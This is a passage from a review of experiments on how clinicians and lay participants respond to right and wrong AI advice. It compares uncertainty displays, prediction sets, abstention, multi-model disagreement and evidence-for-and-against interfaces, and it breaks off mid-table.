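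*The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) used a model's real errors instead of planted ones. The model had done well on test images from the collection used to build it, but it was right on only 12 of 21 examinations of arms and hands from an Australian hospital, and it gave one of its wrong verdicts with 99.3% confidence. In the study, 54 student radiographers and 40 qualified ones each judged three examinations, first alone, then with a heatmap, and finally with the model's yes-or-no verdict and its percentage confidence.

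Correct verdicts raised accuracy from 49.2% to 62.6%, and wrong ones lowered it from 62.3% to 57.5%. Heatmaps alone brought no clear benefit, and accuracy on examinations that showed an abnormality fell after participants saw the heatmaps. Students said they had changed their minds after 32.7% of the verdicts, compared with 19.3% for qualified radiographers. However, overall accuracy before any feedback was 52%, close to guessing on a yes-or-no question, and more than 40% of participants viewed the X-rays on a phone.

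### Does experience protect?

In all four studies that compared levels of experience, the more experienced group was more accurate under wrong advice.

| Task | What the figures compare | Less experienced | More experienced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | Right advice, wrong advice | 79.7%, 19.8% | 82.3%, 45.5% |
| Eardrums | No advice, wrong advice | 35%, 17% (students) | 56%, 36% (11 years or more) |
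| X-rays | No advice, wrong advice | 59.0%, 49.4% (students) | 68.6%, 64.3% (qualified) |
| Autism records | Wrong advice only | 0 of 4 (in training) | 4 of 6 (training complete) |

Experienced people do not necessarily resist bad advice better. In the eardrum study, the most experienced physicians' accuracy fell by 20 points and the students' by 18. Hedman and colleagues write that wrong suggestions did not mislead the most experienced group, because it scored 0.9 on an index of automation bias and only values above 1 count as misleading. The drop in accuracy contradicts this. The experienced physicians did lose a smaller share of their initial right answers, just over a third compared with half for the students. Much of their advantage under wrong advice came from diagnosing more eardrums correctly to begin with.

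Experience could also be a disadvantage if it makes people dismiss good advice. Leroy and colleagues suggest this because, when the tool was right, fully trained clinicians were right in only nine of 16 decisions (56%), compared with 11 of 16 (69%) for trainees. The larger samples show no such disadvantage. With right advice, the most experienced physicians gained 16 points on eardrums and the students 14, and qualified radiographers gained slightly more than students. *Artificial intelligence as a second reader for pneumothorax detection* (2026) reports that emergency specialists improved by 42.6 points on subtle cases of collapsed lung, and concludes that experience is not a sufficient safeguard.

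The harm from wrong advice varies much more between studies than between levels of experience, and one likely reason is that some studies used harder cases. The X-rays that the model got wrong were easier for people than the ones it got right, so participants had better grounds for rejecting its answer, and they lost about 5 points. In the eardrum study, the cases with wrong advice were harder than the rest, and participants lost 16 points. Even specialists can be unsure which category a mammogram belongs in, so a neighboring category may have seemed acceptable.

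The studies also gave participants different reasons to trust the advice. Dratsch and colleagues began with ten correct suggestions. The X-ray model was wrong in nine of 21 examinations, and average trust in it fell by 0.7 on a five-point scale in both groups. But people do not always accept wrong advice after a run of correct advice. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026), a pilot study mostly of nurses, the first four recommendations in each of two series were correct. The first wrong recommendation was accepted by 16 of 34 participants in one series and 12 of 34 in the other. Over the whole study, in which more than half of the recommendations were wrong, participants accepted 50% of the wrong ones and about 84% of the correct ones.

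The procedure probably mattered too. In the Pakistani trial, physicians could leave the advice unread, which reduces the average effect. In the eardrum and X-ray studies, people gave their own answer before they saw any advice. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians tend to defer more when the AI's answer comes first. These explanations are after-the-fact guesses, because the studies differ in several ways at once and none varied difficulty, trust and error rate separately.

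### From planted errors to patients

Experiments that plant errors in a tool's advice can show that clinicians are susceptible to wrong advice and, if they include a comparison with unaided decisions, how often clinicians give up a right answer because of it. The rate of harm in practice also depends on how often the tool is wrong, how often the clinician would have been right without it, and whether someone catches the mistake in time. In the eardrum study, people abandoned a right answer after wrong advice in 174 of 5,439 decisions (3.2%). If the AI had been wrong 1% of the time instead of 14%, all else equal, the figure would have been about 0.2%.

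Other things would probably change in real use. People may check less when a tool is almost never wrong, so each error could do more damage. The errors may also differ, because a researcher can plant one that is unusually easy to spot or put it in a case that a real model would get right. If models and clinicians tend to fail on the same cases, wrong advice would turn fewer correct answers into wrong ones, but clinicians would also be less likely to notice that the advice is wrong.

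Sánchez objects that 12 wrong suggestions in 40 mammograms is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use. That is a good reason not to apply the 60-point gap to breast screening, but some deployed tools are wrong very often. Sánchez also reports that about 88% of the alerts from one widely used sepsis model were false.

The experimental setting could make errors more or less common than they are in practice. Participants have no patient to protect, so they may take less care, but they may also have more time. According to an editorial on the hospital study, quoted by AuntMinnieEurope, the usual time pressure on clinicians would make such errors worse. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) notes that most randomized studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation,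 a physician who doubts the advice can ask another question or examine the patient again.

Even a reliable estimate of the harm from wrong advice would not be enough to decide whether a tool is worth using, because right advice helps. In the eardrum study, the average gain from right advice equaled the average loss from wrong advice, so a tool with those effects would improve accuracy if it was right more than half the time. The threshold is stricter in the hospital study. Without heatmaps, the gain was 2.9 points and the loss was 11.3, so the two balance when about one prediction in five comes from the biased model.

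Clinicians in practice also see what happens to their patients, but this may not teach them when a tool is wrong. In one experiment in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (2026), an AI system wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. The physicians could see that patients recovered at the same rate whatever their classification, but they still gave the treatment more often to the "highly sensitive" patients and judged it more effective for them. Physicians did the same in a second experiment, in which the treatment had no effect on anyone.

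## Experiments on showing uncertainty and disagreement between models

Patients' outcomes may not show clinicians when a tool was wrong, so designers have tried putting warnings on the screen. A warning helps only if it appears beside a larger share of wrong answers than of right ones. Suppose a tool gives the right answer for 80 of 100 patients, and a warning appears beside 15 of the 20 wrong answers and 20 of the 80 right ones. Answers with a warning are then wrong in 15 of 35 cases (43%), and answers without one in 5 of 65 (8%). The warning is informative, but a reviewer who rejected every marked answer would reject 20 right answers to avoid 15 wrong ones. It is more sensible to re-examine the marked cases, though reviewers may not do so.

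### Confidence numbers

The simplest way to warn of uncertainty is to show a low percentage. Many image classifiers produce a percentage for each possible diagnosis, but Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) caution in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that these figures, known as softmax values, are not necessarily calibrated, because the software only rescales its raw outputs to fall between 0 and 1. A high figure can therefore accompany a wrong answer, as it did in Rainey and colleagues' X-ray experiment. Developers can correct the figures using patients with known diagnoses, but doing this well for every kind of patient takes a lot of data.

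A calibrated probability is worth showing because the most likely diagnosis is not always the one to act on. Hullman and colleagues describe a doctor who assesses photographs of skin conditions online. If the model gives a moderate probability to a rare but deadly disease, the doctor may send the patient straight to a specialist, even though a harmless condition is more likely. A screen that showed only the most likely diagnosis would hide the reason for the referral.

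But people also respond to numbers that contain no information. Du, Liu and Xian (2026), in *Automation bias in teachers’ evaluation of student writing*, had 214 university teachers grade the same student paper, accompanied by a report from a fictitious AI detector that put the share of AI-written text at either 7% or 87%. Teachers who saw 87% gave the paper a lower mark and lower ratings for originality, language and logical structure. Suspecting that a chatbot wrote the text might be a good reason to doubt the student's originality, but not to rate the text's logic lower. No group graded the paper without a report, so the high number may have lowered the marks, the low number may have raised them, or both. The participants were professionals doing a familiar task, but only 16 of them had used such a detector before, and none was acting as a judge or clinician.

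A 20% risk estimate is much firmer with an interval from 18% to 22% than with one from 5% to 45%. UCSF has registered a randomized vignette trial to test whether 95% intervals improve diagnosis when physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners assess patients with chest pain or shortness of breath. The trial also tests whether clinicians do better when the display uses Bayes's rule to combine the AI's result with a starting probability, so that they don't have to do it in their heads.

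### Words and traffic lights

A language model can express doubt in its prose. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Kim and colleagues in which first-person expressions of uncertainty reduced over-reliance when people looked up information. The usefulness of such phrases depends on how well the model can tell when it should be unsure. One way to avoid relying on that ability is to have other models rate the answer.

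Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, tried this. Their earlier trial had shown that flawed ChatGPT recommendations could mislead physicians with AI training. In the new one, 72 physicians with such training judged six written cases, and each could open a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 or ignore it. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw the recommendations alone. The treatment group saw two kinds of cue with them:

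- The model's accuracy on standard medical test questions, which was the same for every case.
- A rating of the recommendation for that particular case, shown both as a number and as a traffic light.

According to the trial's registry entry, from Lahore University of Management Sciences, three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each generated a confidence score for the recommendation, and the software averaged the three scores. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, green if it was 100%, and orange otherwise. If the usual accuracy were 80%, for example, an average of 79% would be red, and both 81% and 99% would be orange.

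Reviewers scored the physicians' reasoning much as in the earlier trial, again without knowing each physician's group. Qazi and colleagues report that the treatment group scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). This is good evidence that some warning displays improve physicians' reasoning about written cases, not just their trust or estimates.

A designer cannot tell from this experiment which part of the display to copy. The general accuracy figure may have made physicians more skeptical of every recommendation, in which case the numerical ratings and colored lights were unnecessary. Or the figure may have had no effect, and the case-specific ratings may have led physicians to reconsider the right cases. The numerical rating and the colored light always appeared together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects either. Separating all these effects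 would take more groups, with some physicians seeing only the accuracy figure, some only the numerical rating and some only the light.

The difference matters outside the experiment because general skepticism helps when half of the recommendations contain errors, as they did here, but could do harm when nearly all of them are right. The overall score is equally consistent with a gain of about 15 points on the three flawed cases and no loss on the others, and with a larger gain on the flawed cases and some loss on the sound ones.

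The planted errors may also have been unusually easy for the rating models to catch. The researchers inserted errors into GPT-5.1's advice, then asked GPT-5.1 and two other models how confident they were in the result. A model might well reject a mistake that someone else inserted but approve one of its own. Since models often share errors, the other two might approve it as well, and the light would stay orange.

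The display also showed only the average confidence of its three models, so physicians could not see when the models disagreed. Confidence ratings of 95%, 95% and 20% average 70%, as do three ratings of 70%. In the first case, one model may have detected something that the others missed, and a physician who saw only the average would not know to look for it.

### Prediction sets

Instead of one diagnosis and a percentage, a tool can list every diagnosis that remains plausible. Conformal prediction is a method for deciding how long the list should be. The developer chooses a coverage rate, such as 90%, and the method produces lists, called prediction sets, that contain the right answer at least that often on average. It works with any model, including one whose percentages are poorly calibrated. Hullman and colleagues describe the most common version, which in a small example goes like this:

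1. Take 19 past patients whose diagnoses are known and whom the developers did not use to train the model.
2. Give each patient a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to the correct diagnosis. If the model gave the correct diagnosis 70%, the score is 0.30. A high score means that the model gave the truth little weight.
3. Multiply the coverage rate by the number of patients plus one, and round up if necessary. Here 0.90 × 20 = 18, so the 18th smallest of the 19 scores becomes the cut-off.
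4. For a new patient, calculate the same score for every possible diagnosis and list each one whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

If the 18th smallest score is 0.85, the list will include every diagnosis to which the model gives a probability of at least 15%. For a new patient whose figures are 48% for eczema, 34% for psoriasis, 12% for melanoma and 6% for a fungal infection, the list is eczema and psoriasis.

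The guarantee comes from ranking the new patient's score for the true diagnosis, which nobody knows yet, alongside the 19 known scores. If the new patient is like a random draw from the same population, that score is equally likely to take any of the 20 places from smallest to largest. It therefore has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest, in which case the true diagnosis is on the list.

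The 90% is an average over many possible groups of 19 calibration patients and many new patients. A hospital buys a tool with one fixed cut-off, which may give lower coverage. With only 19 calibration patients, there is about an 8% chance that its long-run coverage is below 80%. More calibration patients make this less likely. Coverage can also differ between groups of patients. If the lists are right for 95% of 900 straightforward patients and 45% of 100 difficult ones, they are right for 900 of the 1,000, so the tool still achieves 90% overall. The guarantee no longer applies if a hospital's patients come to differ from those in the calibration group.

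The coverage guarantee of a conformal prediction set does not apply to the individual patient. Hullman and colleagues note that applied papers sometimes wrongly describe these sets as personalized measures of uncertainty. *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, a lung cancer study, comes close to this mistake when it argues that a clinical model must convey how much confidence a prediction warrants for the individual patient, and offers conformal prediction as the way to do so. A physician who reads "90%" beside a list will probably make the same mistake unless the screen prevents it.

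The method can also omit the very diagnosis that a cautious physician would want to rule out. In the example, it left out melanoma because the model gave it a probability below 15%, regardless of the consequences of missing it. *Certify, Report, or Refuse* (2026) presents a version that specifically limits severe errors. In two of its three imaging applications, COVID-19 and skin lesions, there were enough data to certify a 5% limit. None of the three had enough severe cases to certify a 1% limit, even if the system had made no errors. A system that fails in 1% of severe cases has about a 5% chance of getting 299 in a row right, so even the simplest test needs about 300 severe cases without a failure.

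A set of possible labels often includes the correct one when the model's first choice is wrong. In *Probing, Fusion, and Trustworthiness* (2026), which applied such sets to several cancer classification tasks, the set contained the correct label in 79.7% of the cases that the model had misclassified. One breast cancer patient's set had three entries that differed on the status of HER2, a protein that affects the choice of treatment, and the paper suggests further laboratory tests before treatment in such a case. However, the 79.7% figure does not measure what physicians would do with the sets. Containing the correct label is also not enough to make a set useful, since a set of every possible diagnosis would always contain the right one.

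Hullman and colleagues doubt that sets are as useful as probabilities, because a set does not show which of its members is most credible. A physician who wants to guard against the worst outcome can choose the treatment that does the least harm across the whole set, but there is no obvious rule for using a set for any other aim. A physician may also know something that favors a diagnosis outside the set, such as that a mole has changed shape, and the set does not show how close that diagnosis came to the cut-off. The lung cancer prototype avoids some of these problems by showing probabilities beside the set. A trial could test whether the set then adds anything by showing one group of clinicians both and another group only the probabilities.

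### Abstention

A tool can also give no answer when it is likely to be wrong. Developers usually evaluate this by simulation, substituting answers that clinicians gave on their own wherever the model abstains. This assumes that a clinician who gets no advice will decide as if the tool did not exist. The proposal to abstain whenever models disagree leaves the reviewer no worse off only if the same assumption holds.

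*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment with 259 clinicians from nine US states. Working from written case descriptions, each clinician decided how to treat patients with acute respiratory failure, first three without AI and then six with a tool that scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease. One group of 125 saw all the scores. For the other 134, the tool hid the wrong scores and displayed a message that the model "defers to you". Before continuing, these clinicians had to confirm that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the disease.

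For conditions the tool got wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw the wrong score. Hiding the score prevented part of this drop. However, clinicians who saw the "defers" message, especially those who had never used AI in practice, left diseases untreated more often than clinicians without AI. Jabbour and colleagues point out that, in respiratory failure, leaving a disease untreated may be more dangerous than treating one that is absent.

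Physicians seem to have read the message as weak evidence against the disease, despite the confirmation. A physician who sees a high score for heart failure and no score for pneumonia may feel that heart failure is enough to explain the patient's condition. The experiment did not test this explanation, but if it is right, withholding every score for a patient might do less harm than withholding the score for one disease and showing the others.

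The experiment also gave abstention an advantage that no hospital could. The researchers knew the diagnoses and hid every wrong score, along with a few right ones that made up about 11% of those hidden, whereas a real tool has to guess which of its scores are wrong. *PolypSAM-Open* (Hasan, Shahriar and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that measures how far a colonoscopy image lies from the polyps it has learned, so that it can reject surgical instruments instead of outlining them as polyps. It separated instruments from polyps with an AUC of 0.95, while a standard version scored 0.43, which is worse than chance. A measure of unfamiliarity would not catch a model's mistakes on familiar kinds of images.

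When a tool gives no advice on one case, this may affect how people use its advice on the next. Wolczynski and colleagues had 455 online participants, who were not selected for professional expertise, make eight personal finance decisions. Each decision had two good options and some clearly worse ones. One group received AI advice every time. The researchers told the other group that the AI would give advice when its input was likely to help, but they randomly picked two of the third to sixth decisions on which it gave none. On the last two decisions, everyone received a recommendation for a good option they had not chosen.

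Among the 115 people who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% accepted these last recommendations if the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% if it had always advised. Among the other 340, the corresponding figures were 68.1% and 73.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance among the confident participants. When their first answer was wrong, those who always received advice accepted it 56.7% of the time early on and 41.4% later, while acceptance in the abstention group started at 60.6% and did not fall.

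The paper attributes this to reduced effort, since confident participants reported less effort in weighing up advice when the AI sometimes abstained. That may be part of the explanation, but the paper estimates that reduced effort accounts for only about 2.3 percentage points of the increase in acceptance. Participants' belief in their own skill predicted the effect, but their actual accuracy did not, so confident specialists might respond the same way. Because the AI's advice was always good, the experiment cannot show whether people who had seen it abstain would also accept more bad advice. A clinician might reasonably conclude that a tool that sometimes abstains must be reliable when it answers.

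### Separate answers from several models

Showing each model's answer gives the reviewer the most information but also the most to sort out. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) studied how 348 lay crowdworkers in Japan responded to panels of AI advisers. Each participant made 50 predictions of one kind: whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, whether a defendant in the COMPAS data would reoffend within two years, or whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to meet a partner again. Participants gave their own answer, saw the advice and the reasons for it, and answered again. The advisers were decision trees, simple models that reach an answer by checking features of a case in sequence, and each was right on exactly 35 of the 50 cases.

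In the main experiment, 260 participants saw one, three or five advisers. Accuracy was higher with three advisers than with one for income (73.7% compared with 70.6%) and dating (medians of 68% and 64%), but not clearly higher for reoffending. Five advisers were not clearly better than one on any task. In a test with another 88 people, giving the advisers faces, names and a conversational style made no clear difference to accuracy.

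Agreement among the advisers strongly influenced people. The table shows how people with three advisers responded when their first answer differed from the majority's.

| Task | Advisers' votes | Switched when the majority was right | Kept their answer when the majority was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 3–0 | 90% | 21% |
| Income | 2–1 | 46% | 60% |
| Reoffending | 3–0 | 54% | 42% |
| Reoffending | 2–1 | 31% | 75% |
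| Dating | 3–0 | 59% | 32% |
| Dating | 2–1 | 37% | 65% |

One dissenting adviser made people much more likely to keep their right answers (higher relative self-reliance) and much less likely to correct their wrong ones (lower relative AI reliance). These effects roughly offset each other, so visible disagreement reduced reliance on the majority without helping people tell when the majority was right. People whose initial answers conflicted with the majority ended up right 47% to 51% of the time after a split vote and 53% to 57% after a unanimous one.

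With panels of five, accuracy rose after advice when the vote was 4–1, but did not clearly change on any of the three tasks when the vote was 3–2. Participants also became less confident after a 3–2 vote. This was reasonable, because a 3–2 split among equally accurate advisers contains little more information than one adviser's opinion, which also left participants little to gain in accuracy. Tsuchiya and Baba instead attribute the lack of improvement to confusion, which some participants did complain of.

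The researchers also did not choose when the advisers would disagree. The cases on which they disagreed were probably harder, so the comparison mixes the effect of seeing a dissent with the difficulty of the case. The advantage of three advisers over one is also hard to interpret, because a majority of three can be more accurate than any one of them. People might have done just as well if they had seen only the majority's answer. Testing that would require showing the same cases to two groups, one that sees the individual votes and one that sees only the result.

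*Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar display with specialists. Thirty-two ear, nose and throat clinicians listened to recordings of hoarse patients and chose among seven categories, from a healthy voice to cancerous or precancerous growths. One to two weeks later, they saw their earlier answers alongside a card showing an AI model's preferred category, its reasons and how many of its "readings" favored each category.

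Accuracy rose from 49.8% to 56.8%. It rose by 14.7 points when the model was right and fell by 8.7 when it was wrong, so showing the count did not prevent over-reliance. The count may have reduced over-reliance, but there is no way to know because no clinicians saw the card without it. Some of the improvement may also have come from hearing the patients a second time.

The count was less informative than it looked, partly because all the readings came from one model. A typical patient made three recordings, and the model assessed each recording, each pair and all three together, giving seven readings. Each recording contributed to four of the seven, so one misleading recording could influence a majority of them. Hou and colleagues say the count reflects how stable the answer is for that patient and is not a calibrated probability.

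Even so, the minority readings were useful for detecting cancer. The model's preferred category, which followed the most common reading, identified 26 of 35 patients with cancerous or precancerous growths. An alert triggered when at least two in seven readings indicated such growths identified 30, but raised nine more false alarms among the other 160 patients. In a later group of patients, the alert identified 33 of 38 and the preferred category only 24. The clinicians never saw the alert, so its effect on their decisions is unknown. But the results suggest that when missing a disease is dangerous, a screen should draw attention to a minority of readings that indicate it, which showing only the majority answer would hide.

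### Disagreement among human experts

Disagreement among specialists, unlike disagreement among models, may mean that a case has no agreed answer. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) cites an experiment by Schaekermann and colleagues, *Ambiguity-Aware AI Assistants for Medical Data Analysis* (2020), which compared two assistants used by medical experts. Both suggested labels for medical recordings and gave a measure of uncertainty. One also marked the cases on which experts were likely to disagree and gave arguments for the competing labels. Experts who used it reviewed a larger share of the contentious cases. The warning therefore directed their attention as intended, but this result does not establish that their final labels were better.

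The researchers based their warnings on real discussions among experts. There is evidence against using the model's own uncertainty as a substitute for the experts' disagreement, although that would be easier. *Validation of conformal prediction in cervical atypia classification* compared conformal prediction sets for images of cervical samples with the sets of labels experts gave the same images. The two matched exactly only about a third of the time. A pathologist who saw two categories in a prediction set could not assume that colleagues were divided between them, or that colleagues agreed when the set had only one.

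## Experiments on showing reasons, alternatives and contrary evidence

A prediction set or a split vote shows that another answer is possible, but not why it might be right. A tool can also list alternatives with reasons for each, or give reasons against its own recommendation. If a program suggests pneumonia, for example, a list that adds heart failure and a clot in the lung could remind a physician of a disease they had overlooked. But even a long list may include no evidence against pneumonia. Contrary evidence, such as the absence of a fever, gives the physician something to check even if the tool names no other disease.

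### What the designs should change

*Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (Miller, 2023) describes two imaginary friends who give advice. Bluster always gives an opinion on the right decision and defends it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you plan to do and offers evidence for and against it, but no opinion. Miller argues that most decision-support tools resemble Bluster, and that people either fixate on the recommendation or ignore it. Miller proposes evaluative AI, which helps reviewers narrow down the options and shows the evidence for and against whichever one they choose to examine, without necessarily recommending any.

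Miller gives the example of a tool that narrows seven possible diagnoses of a skin lesion to three. When a physician selects basal cell carcinoma, a common skin cancer, the tool shows the evidence for it (the lesion's color, scarring and occasional bleeding) and the evidence against it (its asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of color). The physician can then examine the other two diagnoses in the same way.

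The expected benefit is that reviewers will test their own ideas instead of judging the machine's. Miller cites a study of trainee anesthesiologists in which the best performers formed an early idea and then looked for evidence against it. Those who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept every option open did not do much better. Miller concedes that people who ignore explanations may ignore evidence too, and recommends the approach only for important decisions with time to explore the options. Many release hearings would not qualify because they last only a few minutes. At a talk, all but three of more than 100 people preferred Prudence, but this does not show that they would make better decisions with it.

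Cabitza, Famiglini and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, propose a tool that presents the case for two opposite diagnoses and leaves the clinician to decide between them, as a judge would. They want to reduce automation bias and preserve clinicians' sense that the decision is their own. Fregosi (2025), in *How to Explain in XAI?*, calls the two arguments "perorative", meaning that they are meant to persuade and are not necessarily factual. Reviewers therefore could not reasonably treat them as a summary of what the data support, as they could the evidence in Miller's tool. Fregosi also predicts that clinicians will diagnose more accurately with a single recommendation but feel more confident and responsible with opposing arguments.

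Dissenting explanations use model multiplicity by showing the reviewer both answers, and the reasons for each, when two models disagree about a case. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023) compare an explanation to one side's argument in court, which may unduly persuade a judge who hears only that side. They expect the second explanation to make people less likely to accept a wrong answer just because it came with a plausible reason.

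An AI devil's advocate usually challenges people's views rather than a tool's recommendations. In *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026), a language model follows a group's discussion of job applicants, identifies the current favorite and argues for a rival in at most 75 words, without inventing facts about either. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes a version for groups in which one member may be afraid to disagree. That person can privately send the AI a counterargument, which it includes in its own messages without revealing the source. A junior doctor at a case conference might use something similar.

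Participants' comments in *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (2025) were mixed. One junior member said the AI's objections made them feel less alone in disagreeing. Another thought the AI was not worth the extra effort if the group would reach the same decision anyway. Feeling less alone might encourage people to speak up, but these comments do not show that any group made a better decision.

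### Evidence for and against each option

Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled test of Miller's idea. Their tool gives each fact a "weight of evidence" for each option:

weight = log [ P(fact if the option is true) ÷ P(fact if another option is true) ]

A positive weight supports the option and a negative weight counts against it. In the earlier example, the judge learns a fact that is three times as common among people who miss court as among people who appear, so its weight would be log 3. Adding log 3 to the log odds triples the odds.

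The 302 participants, recruited online, judged whether each of 12 houses had a low, medium or high price. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about six of them. One group saw the model's answer and the evidence on it. A second group saw the same evidence without the answer. The third group, used to test evaluative AI, saw evidence for and against each of the three price levels and no recommendation.

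| | Answer and its evidence | Evidence on the hidden answer | Evidence on all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |

Showing evidence on every option instead of a recommendation reduced over-reliance by about 21 percentage points and increased under-reliance by about 7. The gain outweighs the loss when the model is wrong half the time, but if the same rates held for a better model, the loss would be larger once the model was right more than about three-quarters of the time. The threshold may be lower, because someone who rejects one wrong price can still choose another wrong one.

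Le and colleagues describe the lower Brier score as better accuracy. Their version of the score combines whether an answer was right with how confident the participant was in it, so it may have improved partly because participants were less sure of their wrong answers. That could still be useful, since an unsure physician may order another test.

Removing the recommendation also does not always hide the model's choice, because a participant can work it out by adding up the weights if the options start out equally likely. For one house, all the evidence on "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high". Every participant chose medium, but the price was high. A reviewer who sees only the model's evidence cannot tell that the model has weighed it wrongly, although one with private information might still notice.

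A second experiment, reported in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024), was less favorable. Kornowicz asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the chance that each of four strangers earned more than the median, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Those in the evaluative AI group could click to see the evidence for and against. Their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.230, compared with 0.200 for people without help and 0.173 for people who saw only the AI's probability. Answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The differences between groups could be due to chance, partly because each person made only four estimates.

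People in the evaluative AI group took about 10 seconds longer per estimate than people without help, and 57 of the 91 opened the evidence every time. When they described how they had decided, only 55% mentioned any of the facts about the strangers, compared with 92% of people who had no AI. Kornowicz suggests that participants were relying on the tool to do some of their thinking, which is what Miller wanted to prevent. However, descriptions written afterwards are weak evidence of how people reasoned.

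Two differences between the studies might explain their results. Le and colleagues displayed the evidence automatically and used a model that was wrong on half of the houses. Kornowicz had participants click buttons to see the evidence, and the model would have been right about 15 of the 20 strangers in the pool. Neither experiment tested the experts Miller had in mind. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents a program that shows evidence for and against several skin cancer diagnoses, so researchers could run a similar trial with dermatologists.

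### Dissent and opposing arguments

To test dissenting explanations, Reingold and colleagues asked 178 people online to decide which of 20 hotel reviews were genuine. The main model was 87% accurate on such reviews and a second model 79%, and they disagreed on 10% of them. The researchers used only reviews on which the two disagreed, and the main model was wrong about eight of the 20. All participants saw its answer. Depending on their group, they also saw one of the following:

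- no explanation
- the words in the review that supported the answer
- those words, plus the second model's answer and the words that supported it
- the words that the main model counted for and against its answer

The second model's dissent reduced over-reliance compared with both a single explanation and the main model's own evidence for and against. An objection may therefore have more effect when it comes from another model. But the participants who saw the dissent also read a sentence stating that another model had reached the opposite answer, and that sentence might have reduced over-reliance even without the highlighted words.

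Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but with only about 45 people in each, Reingold and colleagues could have missed a modest gain. On a yes-or-no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one. So if overall accuracy really stayed the same, participants must have lost as many right answers on the other 12 reviews as they gained on the eight. Reingold and colleagues suggest that dissent may help people calibrate their trust. The results are equally compatible with a general loss of trust in the main model, and participants who saw the dissent did report the least trust. A dissenting vote had much the same effect in Tsuchiya and Baba's experiment on panels of AI advisers.

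They also show how to create a dissenting model where none exists. A developer can add the case to the training data with the opposite answer and use fewer other examples, which gives the added case more influence. With 320 training examples, this reversed the answer for 91% of reviews, and the resulting models were still 84% accurate on average.

When two independently built models disagree, a reviewer has a reason to doubt the first one's answer. An objection gives no such reason if a developer can produce one for almost any answer, right or wrong, and then only its content can help the reviewer. The same is true of objections from a devil's advocate who always opposes the majority. A screen that displayed "another model disagrees" without mentioning that someone had trained that model to disagree would mislead a judge or physician.

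Cabitza and colleagues asked eight spine surgeons and eight radiologists to look for fractures in 18 difficult X-rays of the spine, first alone and then with two heatmaps, one supporting "fracture" and the other "no fracture". Overall accuracy increased by 0.24. Experienced participants improved significantly on complex cases (p = 0.045), while less experienced ones benefited less, perhaps because weighing two opposing arguments took too much effort.

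This is encouraging but weak evidence. As in the study of hoarse patients, some of the improvement may have come from looking at the case a second time. The study also cannot show that opposing arguments reduce automation bias, because nobody received an ordinary recommendation, so clinicians had no wrong recommendation to resist.

*Judicial Protocols in Diagnostic AI*, by Fregosi, Natali and Cabitza, describes a larger experiment that should provide a better comparison. The participants are medical students and clinicians in Milan, and the researchers were still collecting data in 2025. Each participant diagnoses five patients with a single recommendation for each, then five more with two opposing diagnoses for each. Some participants get both diagnoses from one system, while others see two systems each defend a different diagnosis. Fregosi expects a system that contradicts itself to look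 incoherent, and a conflict between two systems to look more like a disagreement between experts.

Fregosi and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed order could distort the results, because participants may learn from the first five cases or anchor their later judgments on them. The opposing arguments also have an advantage in the experiment because one of the two diagnoses is always correct, whereas a tool in a hospital could present good arguments for two wrong ones.

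### A list of diagnoses or a chain of reasoning

There is much more evidence from professionals on listing alternatives. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized experiment on 101 American radiologists with an average of 13.6 years of medical experience. The radiologists each read 20 real cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images per case, and typed a diagnosis for each, for a total of 2,020 assessments.

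Twenty-four radiologists worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, in one of three formats:

- A single diagnosis with little or no explanation (24 radiologists).
- The five most likely diagnoses in order, each with a short justification (30 radiologists).
- One diagnosis with the reasoning that led to it, step by step (23 radiologists).

The researchers left GPT-4's mistakes in place. The last column of the table covers cases where both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong. For the list, only the first answer counts.

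| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 30.6% |
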